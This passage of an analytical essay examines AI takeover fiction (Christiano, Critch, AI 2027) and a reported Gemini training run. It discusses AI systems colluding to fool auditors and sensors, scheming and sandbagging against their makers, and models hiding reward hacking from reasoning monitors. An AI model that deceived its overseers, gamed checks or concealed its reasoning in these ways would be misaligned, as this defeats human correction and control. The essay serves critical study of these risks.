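Forum stories give a smaller role to the killer robots, hateful machines and laboratory escapes common in popular stories about dangerous AI. In Christiano's story, drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to their owners. Society solves the problem with new regulations, more cameras and "complicated book-keeping", which together make somebody liable for any damage a drone causes. Critch's stories have no villain because he wanted to describe extinctions that no single person or machine causes.

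*AI 2027* is closer to the older plots, because Agent-4 schemes against its makers. But it doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems loyal. It already handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, and it will get to design its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Gyges, the blogger who objected to OpenBrain's resemblance to OpenAI, found this unconvincing and thought the story gave no good reason why such a capable AI didn't also try to earn its own money, bribe executives or offer itself to another company.

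### Commerce as the way control changes hands

If people lose control of AI by delegating too much to it, they will probably do most of the delegating through purchases, contracts and job descriptions, because that is how they delegate now. Christiano's story follows the process step by step:

1. Companies let AI systems run factories, shipping and investment. The boom makes people rich, and investors are afraid of missing out.
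2. The systems' decisions become too complicated for people to judge. The case for an investment may depend on a strange forecast of electricity prices.
3. People judge the systems by results instead. Amazon pays its shareholders, and financial advisers make the numbers in their clients' accounts go up.
4. Chief executives are left deciding how to delegate. They can still talk as if they understand the business, but only because AI assistants supply their talking points.
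5. People could still shut the new factories down, but a country that did so alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant.

Each step in this sequence has an ordinary commercial or political motive, and nobody intends to give up control. Readers can therefore question these steps more easily than a laboratory escape, which depends on what an AI could do to a security system that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who has worked in a large company can judge whether its managers would accept results they didn't understand.

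*AI 2027* uses a business comparison for a late stage of the same process. By September 2027, OpenBrain's human staff relate to their AIs roughly as a board of directors relates to its company. A board can overrule the people below it but relies on them for most of what it knows.

Companies cancel contracts and dismiss managers all the time, so although business detail can explain why people hand over work to AI, the author needs something more to explain why they can't take it back. Christiano relies on military rivalry. Critch has the companies defend their facilities well and make people dependent on them for basic needs. In Gwern's story, the danger comes from a training run, not from anything the company sells, so the researcher's weekly day in the office has little to do with how people lose control.

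### Barthes's barometer

The French critic Roland Barthes wrote the best-known account of apparently useless detail, the 1968 essay "The Reality Effect". His main example was a barometer in Gustave Flaubert's novella *A Simple Heart*. The barometer hangs in a widow's living room, above an old piano with a heap of boxes on top. Franczak (2019) explains in *Mrs. Aubain's Barometer* that Barthes took the piano as a sign of the widow's social class and the boxes as a sign of disorder in her life, but found no such purpose for the barometer.

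Two years earlier, Barthes had used a parrot from the same novella as an example of a detail Flaubert needed, because the parrot later becomes very important to the widow's maid. The barometer could be removed (in effect, the deletion test) or replaced with a thermometer (the substitution test) without changing anything else.

Barthes concluded that Flaubert's barometer makes a fictional room seem real because it serves no purpose in the story, as is true of many objects in the real world. *Notation After "The Reality Effect"* (Buurma and Heffernan, 2014) describes such details as losing their ordinary meanings and taking on a single shared one, "We are the real."

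The burrito has a similar effect, but Flaubert was describing a kind of house that already existed, whereas *AI 2027* describes a future that readers know is imagined. The burrito connects that future to an app they may have used that week. Franczak also discusses the sociologist Jean-Claude Passeron, who argued that readers find a novel realistic when they recognise their own historical world in it, and that every detail contributes to this, the parrot as much as the barometer. His account fits the burrito better. Readers who recognise the app can reasonably conclude that the authors know what life was like in 2025, but they learn nothing from it about how a superintelligent AI would behave.

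Buurma and Heffernan object that Barthes's theory makes all realistic details mean the same thing. Applied carelessly to failure stories, it would treat the false Q4 report as just another detail that signals realism, like the barometer in Flaubert's "A Simple Heart". Even the barometer may carry information, since, as the philosopher Jacques Rancière pointed out, only people who control their own time can plan a day around the weather, and the maid in the story can't. Barthes was also interpreting texts, not testing readers, so his essay gives reason to suspect that small details make a story more convincing but doesn't show by how much.

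### Five details put to the test

| Detail | If the author deletes it | If the author substitutes something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false Q4 report (Christiano) | No example of auditors and a factory deceiving people together | An honest mistake would give people less reason to audit the auditors | Causal |
| The consumer welfare standard (Critch) | Readers wonder why the courts don't act | A law against sheer size might let a court break up the companies | Causal |
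| Retirement packages (Critch) | Readers may wonder why the workers go quietly | Mass dismissals without pay could lead to strikes | Disputed |
| Staff who live with rivals' staff (*AI 2027*) | The leaks are harder to picture | Guarded housing would make secrets harder to pass on | Partly causal |
| The burrito (*AI 2027*) | The plot stays the same | A pizza changes nothing, but a company tax return would imply a better assistant | Mostly colour |

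The factory's collusion matters to the story, but the "Q4" in its false report is incidental, since any quarter would do. Christiano describes the collusion alongside two other deceptions, in which a financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while their communications falsely indicate that all is well. People repair each problem differently. They penalise advisers for frauds discovered later, correct false audit figures, and watch the city by satellite. Without the factory, the story would lose one of these repairs, which shape how its measurements eventually fail.

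Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge companies' conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, for example through higher prices. This protects the companies in Critch's story, whose goods are cheap. Because Critch names a particular doctrine, a lawyer can find the gap in his reasoning much more easily than if he had written only that the courts were powerless. The standard applies only in competition law, so a farmer whose water the companies had drained could sue over the water without showing that anyone had paid too much. Critch would then have to explain why that case failed too.

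The retirement packages in Critch's story are harder to classify. Workers who lost their jobs and got nothing might go on strike, or vote for a government that would act while it still could. But Critch argues that competition would push the world back toward the same outcome after such a disturbance. If he is right, the strikes would only delay the ending, and the packages are background detail. A reader who thinks strikes could have saved humanity will call the packages causal. The substitution test can't settle this, because its result depends on Critch's claim about competition, which the story is meant to illustrate.

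The housemates in *AI 2027* add colour, but they are also a security risk. In May 2027, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies, and many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. China, by contrast, builds secure housing for DeepCent's researchers next to their data centre. The leak that affects the plot comes from a spy, who tells China about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the government discovers this by wiretapping employees. The spy plot would work without the housemates, although guarded housing would make spying harder.

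The burrito adds almost nothing to the plot, but it indicates how capable the assistants are. They can handle a short errand on a familiar service and ask the user to confirm the purchase. The toothpaste in Kokotajlo's earlier story implies a similarly modest level of ability. In his podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked about a harder task, organising drinks at the office, which he thought would take a person about half an hour. Kokotajlo guessed that by the end of 2025 an agent could "kind of" do it, but would make hilarious mistakes that people would share online. His answer is more informative than the burrito because it covers how often the assistant fails as well as what it attempts.

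Alexander said in the same interview that the scenario concentrates on coding because coding lets AI speed up AI research. By that account, the burrito is outside the main chain of causes, because coding agents could still have sped up the research if assistants had never learned to buy lunch.

### Scott Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027*

Alexander told Patel that he joined the project when he was asked to help with the writing, and that he found it hard to refuse Kokotajlo, who had been willing to lose millions of dollars in stock options rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. When Alexander first read the scenario, it was "a giant, giant spreadsheet".

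Alexander wanted the finished version to address people who hear the heads of AI companies predict artificial general intelligence within a few years, look at today's chatbots, and think the prediction is crazy. He compared the missing steps between the two to transitional fossils, which show how one species developed into another. A month-by-month story could supply those steps and, in the language of fiction writing, "make it feel earned".

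Everyday details help keep people reading and can give them an idea of what daily life would be like. By July 2027 in *AI 2027*, consultants who help businesses adopt AI are doing better than ever, studios make polished video games in a month, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. These details make it easier for readers to imagine their own jobs and families in July 2027 than a graph of computing power would.

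Details that look like colour when tested one at a time can matter as a group. The people in Christiano's story are frightened by what they can't understand, but they are also getting beautiful new homes and great products. He could swap any one of these comforts for another without changing the plot, but if life were getting worse, people would have a much stronger reason to stop the machines.

A plot twist feels earned when earlier scenes have prepared the reader for it, but that preparation doesn't make the twist more likely to happen. Alexander seems to have been aware of the difference, since he described telling the story as the easy part and being right as the hard part. Readers may find the difference harder to see. In the story's July 2027, for example, 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. The company's unpopularity matters to the plot because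 it worries the White House, but the exact percentages could be quite different without changing the plot. They look as solid as the revenue figure for 2026, although the team considered its forecast for 2027 much less well grounded.

Business comparisons can make claims about an AI's motives seem better supported than they are. *AI 2027* likens Agent-4 to a chief executive who resents regulation, though it includes a warning about anthropomorphism. Many readers have come across an executive like that, so the comparison makes Agent-4's attitude easy to understand, but it isn't evidence that training would produce such an attitude.

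Franczak observes that realistic novels mix useless details with ones that will matter later, which hides the author's plan and keeps the ending a surprise. In a failure story, the same mixture makes the steps of the argument harder to find and check.

Gyges's broader complaint about the rewriting was that the thriller material about the race with China overwhelmed the argument about safety, perhaps because Alexander had made the scenario more entertaining. As evidence, Gyges cited an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried about what would happen if China carried on. Another LessWrong user found the answer encouraging, because Vance hadn't dismissed a pause, and because American policymakers had been preoccupied with competition from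 China for more than a decade.

The race with China is more than background detail, however, because it gives the oversight committee its main reason to keep using Agent-4. Alexander's prose is not the only reason the race stands out. He told Patel that the scenario had made things much more concrete for him, and gave the example that he could now see why people worried about an arms race with China. He was describing his first reading, when the scenario was still a spreadsheet.

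## Measurements that look fine while control is lost

The false Q4 report in Christiano's 2021 story looks like good news to everyone who reads it, as long as nobody checks it. The same thing happens on a larger scale in many failure stories, where people watch a figure that used to reflect how things were going, and it stays good while things get worse. This lets an author explain how people could lose control while trying hard to keep it, and it also gives the author an easy way to dismiss good news.

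### Getting what you measure

The idea goes back to the first part of *What failure looks like*. Christiano gives the example of persuading a man called Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many approaches and keep whichever one works. It is much harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether the help succeeded, so the helper has to understand the problem rather than rely on trial and error.

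Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. Christiano therefore expected it to improve AI systems' ability to raise people's reported life satisfaction far more than their ability to help people live good lives.

Economists call a similar problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. If a call centre pays its staff to keep calls short, some staff will hang up on callers.

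Most of Christiano's examples follow the same course, though he doesn't use the name. Police forces reduce complaints, at first perhaps by doing their job better, and eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Rich investors who try to do some good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have done some good.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on LessWrong, finds no clear reason to think this failure is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't treat any of its objections as decisive. One objection is that institutions have always found it easier to pursue what they can measure, and they have survived. Christiano claims that AI will push the measures far beyond the point where they still match what people want. His 2021 story follows a single measure closely enough to explain why people would fail to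 correct it in time, which his 2019 text does not.

### How the reports stay clean

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people watch cameras, audits, bank accounts, satellites and reports. "Dashboard" is a handy word for these, but the story has no single screen that could fail by itself, so Christiano has to explain how dozens of separate checks could all fail.

The early frauds, such as the Ponzi scheme and the factory's false report, happen because people judge the systems by results, and training rewards any result that looks good. In the comments, Christiano gave the example of a system that prepares financial reports. Without being asked to deceive anyone, it considers many versions, predicts how an auditor would react to each, and picks one that deflects the auditor's attention.

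When people discover a fraud later, they penalize the investment system that committed it, and this works well. The system learns that a rising balance is only an early sign of success, and that it will lose out if anything looks suspicious a year later. It can avoid the penalty by being honest or by committing frauds that nobody ever discovers. As long as people discover most frauds, honesty is the safer choice.

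They then make fraud harder to hide. They audit the auditors and put cameras in the auditors' offices in case somebody threatens them. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. AI systems also predict what all the sensors should show, so that anything odd stands out.

Several checks are much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose a fraud has a 10% chance of getting past each of three checks. The chance that it gets past all three is

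0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same software, whoever corrupts the software gets past all of them at once, and the chance could be close to 10% again. Adding a fourth check that uses the software would hardly help.

In the story, the checks gradually lose their independence. Machines build and install the sensors and most of the network that carries the data. Other AI systems maintain the rules that hold everyone accountable. Because nobody seems to be dying, people believe their treaties work, but they can't say what the treaties do. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI, which people have also trained to prevent trouble. Inspectors who take the factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components they can't understand. They can trace a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

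Warnings also stop being useful. At first, watchdog systems can explain why some development might lead to trouble, and people act on what they learn. But a system trained to find frightening explanations will find them whether or not there is any danger. Eventually, ordinary AI auditors always report that nothing is wrong, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report that something is wrong but that nobody could demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Because each kind of auditor gives the same answer every time, people can't use either to tell whether a problem is real.

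False alarms alone would be manageable if people could recognise a weapons factory when they saw one. Suppose one factory in 1,000 secretly makes weapons, and a watchdog flags it along with 5% of the harmless ones. Only one of the about 51 alarms is real, but people would have 51 factories to visit instead of 1,000. In Christiano's story, they can visit all 51 and still not know which one makes weapons.

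By this stage of the story, the monitoring has become very good at preventing disasters that people would see. When forecasts show that a plan would lead to one, somebody stops it. The remaining plans are either safe or dangerous in ways that no camera or audit would reveal. As a result, the reports still look clean at the end of the story, after people have lost control.

The most important step is when machines take over building the sensors. If people had kept even a few hundred cameras that they built, installed and watched themselves, the systems would have had to deceive the people watching those as well. Readers can dispute this step without knowing how an AI thinks. For example, they can ask why an army would give up every sensor its own engineers understood.

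Some of the story's force comes from its rhythm. One forum reader compared it to club music in which the bass always seems about to drop but the pitch just keeps rising. The reader felt that most paragraphs were like the first half of something, followed by another first half. This rhythm suits a plot in which each repair leads to a bigger problem. It also makes disaster feel close, even to people who have not accepted the steps that lead to it.

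Another reader thought the story would read about the same if "complex financial product" replaced "AI", and asked whether the 2008 financial crisis had inspired it. The comparison is useful because people in that crisis relied on ratings of products they didn't understand. But homeowners who ran out of money stopped paying their mortgages, and that couldn't stay hidden for long, whatever the ratings were. For the failure in Christiano's story to stay hidden, the AI systems would also have to hide the equivalent of those missed payments.

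### Cheap goods and honesty tests

In Critch's Production Web, nobody has to falsify anything. Cheap goods make the harm hard to prove, because the prices, though correct, leave out the resources the companies are using up. Better measurements would help more than in Christiano's story, since anyone with the right instrument could measure the oxygen in the air. But better measurements wouldn't help people shut the companies down.

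OpenBrain's honesty tests in *AI 2027* work only on questions whose answers the company can check. Suppose that these make up 60% of the questions, and that a model never lies on them but lies on a quarter of the others. It would lie in

0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1

or 10% of its answers, but the measured rate would be zero. Training that penalised every lie the testers caught would have nothing left to correct.

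During Agent-3's training in the scenario, the rate of detected dishonesty falls. The scenario leaves open whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. Later, when the researchers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, it does better on some alignment research, as if it had been holding back. This result doesn't prove that Agent-4 is disloyal, but it gives the characters evidence to discuss besides the dishonesty rate. By the end of Christiano's story, people have no such independent evidence, because all of it has passed through the same machines.

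Whether the reports stay clean until the end also depends on the AI systems' goals. Christiano's systems aim to make things look good to people, so they have a reason to keep the reports clean forever. He pointed out that a system with some other goal might behave well in training only to gain power. When such a system turned on people, it would only need to make sure that nobody could take its resources back, and wouldn't need to corrupt the sensors. Agent-4 is more like this, and has no use for its honesty scores once people can't stop it. Christiano's systems really do adopt the goal they were trained on, which he considered one of the least realistic parts of his story. He chose this version partly because it was simpler.

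The reports also stay clean only because society is competent enough to catch the early frauds, fix them and keep improving the checks. Christiano doubted that real governments and companies would do this well. He thought another family of stories was likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, people shout at each other, the processes for correcting problems collapse, and nobody thinks the measurements look fine.

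### Why no AI exposes the deception

Readers on the Alignment Forum soon asked why the deception would last. One asked why a security AI couldn't earn a large reward by reporting the plan to take over the cameras. With so many systems competing, it seemed odd that none of them exposed it.

Christiano expected the AI systems to fight all the time in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But many of them would benefit if people were deluded, because each would be rated highly. They might bring this about with or without an explicit agreement.

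He accepted that the plot would fail if an AI could demonstrate the plan in a way people understood. The AI systems wouldn't even need to be rivals, because people would train some of them to explain risks. The story therefore needs a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions between computer systems that would be impractical to simulate.

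Elsewhere in the discussion, while talking about propaganda, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If that holds for cameras too, the inspecting systems would probably detect the manipulation. The difficulty would be getting them to report it truthfully and giving people a way to tell true reports from invented ones.

An inspecting AI might manage this with a prediction instead of an explanation. It could name a camera and a time when its picture would be false, and somebody could go and check. After a few correct predictions, people would have good reason to believe the next one, even if they never understood the plan. This would work only if the other systems tampered with something before the final takeover. The story implies that they tamper with very little until they can tamper with everything, but it doesn't explain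 how they could be sure of success without a rehearsal.

Christiano conceded that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than he was. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but he thought it more likely that AI systems would first have time to solve alignment, or to help people reorganise the world so that the problem mattered less.

Another commenter asked why safety researchers in the story didn't use AI themselves. The commenter suggested having two systems debate a question in front of a human judge, or asking AI advisers to propose better training methods and criticise each other's proposals. Christiano answered that the researchers probably do, and that people trained the systems in the story with methods like these or better ones. He wasn't sure that any of these methods would change the outcome.

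The commenter suggested saying so in the story and describing what happened when the researchers tried. This would have improved the story. In his notes at the end, Christiano acknowledges that a huge amount of alignment work would be under way, some of it done by powerful AI assistants, and that he left it out. Readers who doubt that all of this work would fail therefore have no failed attempt to examine. A scene in which two systems debated whether a factory made weapons, and the judge couldn't follow either of them, would have given specialists something specific to dispute.

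The story also has no real war, only war games. Christiano said this mostly reflected the recent trend, while the reader who raised it thought that rapid technological change might make war more likely. A war would matter a great deal to this plot because it would test a country's defenses in a way the country doesn't design or score itself. In the war games, American cities are safe. If that were false, an enemy attack might reveal this within hours, and people would have a reason to distrust their other reports while they could still act.

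### Whether good news can count against the story

People would see good readings if AI systems were safe, but they would also see them shortly before the disaster in Christiano's story. Anyone who cites good readings as a reason for calm can therefore expect the reply that the story predicted them. If no possible reading would count against a story, readers can't learn from observation whether it is true.

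The usual way to measure the strength of evidence is to divide its probability if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that clean reports are 99% likely if control is quietly slipping away and 99% likely if everything is fine. The ratio is

0.99 / 0.99 = 1

so the reports shouldn't change anyone's mind in either direction. Someone who was worried before seeing them should be exactly as worried afterwards. It would be a mistake to become more worried because the reports are clean, although a reader who has just finished the story may well feel that way.

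The best answer is that the story includes early failures that people can see. Before the reports become useless, people discover frauds, have to correct audits and see defences fail in exercises. Someone who believes the story should expect similar failures in the real world. If companies let AI systems run their factories and investments for years and never caught one cheating, that would be strong evidence against the story.

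As with the early chapters of *AI 2027*, how much this helps depends on what doubters would have expected anyway. Suppose that small failures of this kind are 95% likely if the story is broadly right. They are also quite likely, say 80%, if it is wrong, because new technology often misbehaves before engineers fix it. A reader who gives the story a 10% chance should then update as follows:

| What happens | Ratio | New chance that the story is broadly right |
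|---|---|---|
| People discover small failures | 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19 | About 12% |
| They don't discover any | 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 | About 3% |

The prediction of small failures makes the story refutable, since their absence would be strong evidence against it. Finding such failures is only weak evidence that the story is true.

The theory also covers only the early stages. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano warned that if people are good at stopping small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." He may be right, but that would make the theory harder to test, because a reader who sees small failures, then successful repairs, then years of calm can't tell whether the repairs solved the problem or the failures are now going unnoticed.

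Believing several failure stories at once makes them even harder to test. Clean reports fit Christiano's main story, and widespread fraud fits the messier one he thought more likely, so someone who accepts both can explain either outcome. To avoid this, a forecaster would have to say in advance how likely each outcome was and lose credit if the less likely one occurred.

A better test is to examine how people get their information rather than what it contains. The story can only happen if people come to depend on sensors they didn't build and experts who can't explain what is going on. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI, Christiano said that the most likely dangers involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains. While the reports are still accurate, people can check whether anyone at a power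 company could run the grid without AI advice, or whether an auditor ever counts the stock by hand. The conditions for the story are missing as long as the answers are yes. A no wouldn't prove that a disaster is coming, but it would make clean reports weaker evidence that all is well.

### A training run at Google

In October 2026, Google described a small real case in which a reassuring signal improved while behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

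Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted for LessWrong readers in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

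These percentages measure different things, so it helps to turn them into a single example. If the number of hacks grew in line with the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, hacks that the model didn't mention became about four times as common. Hacks that it did mention fell by a tenth, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly, or used those words less when it wasn't hacking.

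Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training alone, caused the model to mention hacks less. Dragan and Popa used the case to explain why Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The case supports one step in Christiano's mechanism. When training penalises signs of a problem, the signs can disappear faster than the problem does, even if no one intends it. Here, penalising some of the model's words was enough to cause this, without the model having a secret plan.

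Nothing in the case suggests that people were losing control of the model. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the misbehaviour was taking shortcuts on training tasks. Google also found the discrepancy by examining the solutions. The case therefore belongs with the early frauds in Christiano's story, when people can still use a second source of information to correct the first. It provides little evidence about whether they would later lose every such source. People who think the later stages are far-fetched could also have predicted the result, since a model penalised for certain words will probably use them less.

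*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have become more honest, or better at cheating without getting caught. It would help to know whether the testers judged the finished work or the models' descriptions of it, and whether the companies had used similar tests in training. A low rate of cheating is much more reassuring if it comes from a test the models weren't trained to pass.

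## Abrupt and ambiguous endings

Christiano's 2021 story takes well over 2,000 words to reach its catastrophe and fewer than 100 to describe it. Kokotajlo's story from the same year stops before any catastrophe, while Clymer describes one from start to finish. Where an author stops affects what readers can check, because readers who have accepted every earlier step may accept a briefly described final step without examining it.

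### How the stories end

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the systems for detecting problems break down in a single paragraph, and people end up "either dead or totally disempowered". Christiano writes most of this paragraph in the passive voice (data centres "are seized") and never says which machines act, how many there are or whether they had agreed on a plan.

The word "or" covers two very different futures, since people who have lost all power might still live long and comfortable lives. Christiano's claim is more likely to be true because he doesn't choose between them. But a reader who expects machines to take control without killing anyone can't tell whether Christiano would disagree.

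Critch's Production Web ends slowly, as the companies use up what people need "until humans can no longer survive". The sentence describing this is the same in all three main versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, so Critch's rewriting tested the middle of the story but not the end.

*What 2026 looks like* ends with an unanswered question about what chatbots really feel and want. Kokotajlo writes that if anyone knows the answer, "they aren't able to convince others that they know." Gwern's story trails off into empty headings and "The End?", which leaves readers to guess how much of the world survives.

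These endings come at different distances from the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer correct the outcome, whether or not they notice:

| Story | When people lose the ability to change course | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Some time after the monitoring becomes too complicated to understand | Calm, then sudden collapse |
| Critch | Before everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous | Slow loss of resources, then extinction |
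| *What 2026 looks like* | Not reached | The story stops |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About the end of December 2027 | Two and a half years of growing prosperity, then a sudden attack |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Never, though a small group holds most of the power | Prosperity and settlement of the solar system |
| Clymer | Probably before the war, when the AI secretly controls its makers' systems | War, the collapse of society, and confinement of the survivors |

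### Reasons for a short ending

If a story is about how people lose control, the argument may be complete at the point of no return. Christiano wanted to explain how people could come to depend on monitoring they didn't understand, and by the last paragraph he has done so. But the collapse adds a step, because without it the story would be about people who depend on machines and are mostly happy. Readers need a reason to think the machines would use their opportunity, and in this story it is that the machines aim to keep the reports good.

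Another reason for these endings is that the events may be beyond human understanding. In a note where its story splits into different endings, *AI 2027* compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A beginner can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

Confidence that the smarter side will win depends on the position. A grandmaster left with a king and one pawn against a full set of pieces will probably lose. An author who relies only on the AI's intelligence leaves out its other resources, such as robots, money and allies, and what people still control. The *AI 2027* team similarly decided against an ending that just claimed the AI would find a way to win, because it thought the project would lose much of its value. Writing a more specific ending meant accounting for the AI's weaknesses.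 In December 2027 of the race ending, Agent-5 is far cleverer than anyone at OpenBrain but avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off.

Some authors may also keep the ending short to avoid publishing a method of attack. Christiano doesn't mention this concern in his notes on the story. It would justify leaving out methods, but an author could still say how long the takeover lasts, which defences fail and why nobody restores them.

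The simplest reason is that nobody knows what would happen, which seems to have been part of Kokotajlo's difficulty.

### The unpublished chapter on 2027

When Kokotajlo posted the story in August 2021, he said he was publishing the first five years to get feedback that would help him write the rest. In a later comment, he said he had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and had wanted to post the finished part first. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander added that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the story came out and limited what he could say publicly about the future. This may explain why he didn't return to the story, but not why he originally stopped.

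The comment also says that in 2021 his median date for advanced AI was about 2029, but the story moved faster than that as he worked through it year by year. By the end of 2026 in the story, an AI takeover already seemed imminent, and he expected the runaway acceleration of technology to follow by 2029 at the latest.

The published chapters contain few hints of this. One is that in the story's 2023, almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect some kind of point of no return by 2030. Kokotajlo thought the AIs' abilities were a bigger clue. He challenged readers to name any ability that an AI would need to take over, or to speed up AI research, and that the AIs in his 2026 lacked even in a weak form.

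This challenge is useful because people can answer it. Someone might reply that none of those AIs could run a secret project for months without making a silly mistake. But the challenge appears in a comment, and readers who saw only the story had no reason to look for missing abilities. A chapter on 2027 would have given them a takeover scenario to dispute and a date to check.

### Narrators who know too much

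Christiano narrates his story as "we", and sometimes as "I", such as when a financial adviser loses the narrator's money. This suits the early part, in which the narrator is as confused as everyone else. At the end, the narrator reports that the breakdown "leaves no trace on any of our reports", which a person who relied on those reports couldn't know. The narrator also knows that everything is now perfect from the machines' point of view. In the next paragraph, experts look back and don't find the catastrophe very surprising, although people are supposed to be dead or powerless by then.

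A stricter version of Christiano's story would have shown only what people could see, ending on an ordinary good day with the reports still excellent. That would have put readers in the characters' position, but many would have missed the catastrophe. Christiano makes his claim clear by letting the narrator know more than the characters could.

The experts' hindsight is harder to defend. They conclude that nobody could have avoided the catastrophe just by knowing about some sudden event in advance, because people could not have built better sensors fast enough. This is Christiano's own opinion about events he made up, though it reads like the verdict of historians. It also ignores the earlier period when people could still have shut down the new factories. An expert might reasonably have blamed the United States and China for not agreeing to shut them down together.

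In Critch's story, "we humans" realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human existence, and "we" can't stop them. The narrator switches to "humans" and "humanity" in the last two sentences, so the narrator doesn't describe their own extinction.

*AI 2027* has an omniscient narrator outside the story who can report what Agent-5 wants. Even so, the race ending describes December 2027 as "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The word "probably" makes sense as the writing team's own uncertainty, and it usefully reminds readers that the point of no return is an estimate.

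### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, thought the ending of Christiano's story was implausible because some other disaster seemed likely to come first. He suggested that countries, political factions or individuals might use AI to bombard each other with propaganda until people went collectively insane. Alternatively, researchers might use AI to improve alignment and solve the immediate problem, but permanently build in a wrong answer to some deep question about what people should value.

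Christiano replied that the AI systems in his story are still aligned well enough to protect people from propaganda. By the time AI could produce truly dangerous messages, most people would never see them. He imagined that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what each one was meant to achieve.

Dai asked how this would work against a patient attacker. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to correspond with Christiano for years and gradually win him over to an ideology without arousing suspicion. A filter would have to distinguish this from an honest friendship in which two people discuss morality. Dai considered a filter that predicts what a person would normally say and flags anything unusual. But people also say unusual things when they change their minds for good reasons. Their own assistants might warn them that a new opinion could get them blocked,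 and moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. Christiano said he didn't have this kind of filter in mind. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with but didn't seem especially hard in principle, and compared it to cybersecurity.

On the other example, Christiano wasn't sure whether Dai expected the wrong answer to prevent the failure in the story or to cause trouble after people had avoided it. He agreed that, if Dai meant the latter, the story was "a little bit on the pessimistic side" about the immediate problem. He also said that the story as a whole was more pessimistic than his default view. He had warned at the start that in the story alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and guessed that it was around the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect.

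How much Dai's objection matters depends on how long the build-up lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that some other disaster has a 15% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through three years without one is

0.85³ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. Over thirty years, it is less than 1%. Christiano set his story near the fast end of his 3-to-30-year range, and thought this a bit too fast. The speed helps the ending because it leaves less time for anything else to go wrong.

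The objection makes Christiano's ending less likely without making a good outcome more likely, since whatever might come first would also be a disaster. He could have answered it with a short scene in which the filters stop a propaganda campaign. Dai suggested that if people were to be cut off from most outside messages, the story should at least mention it.

### Whether short endings hide weak steps

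A short ending looks suspicious because the author may be hurrying past the weakest step. Kokotajlo admitted something close to this when he said he had stopped at the part he found confusing.

Critch's story also gives grounds for suspicion. People can't stop the companies because the companies' facilities have become "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". Almost the whole plot depends on this claim, and a reader would want to know who built the defences and why governments allowed it. Critch spends about as many words on the loss of farmland and water that follows, although it needs less explanation once nobody can stop the companies.

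The suspicion that a short ending hides weak points is only partly right about Christiano's story. His most pessimistic assumptions, including the failure of alignment research, come before the collapse, so the ending doesn't hide them. But the collapse itself has a weak step, because the machines have to take over the sensors nearly everywhere at once without getting caught. Christiano pointed out that an AI that cared only about its own training data wouldn't need to do this, since it could seize the computers it runs on.

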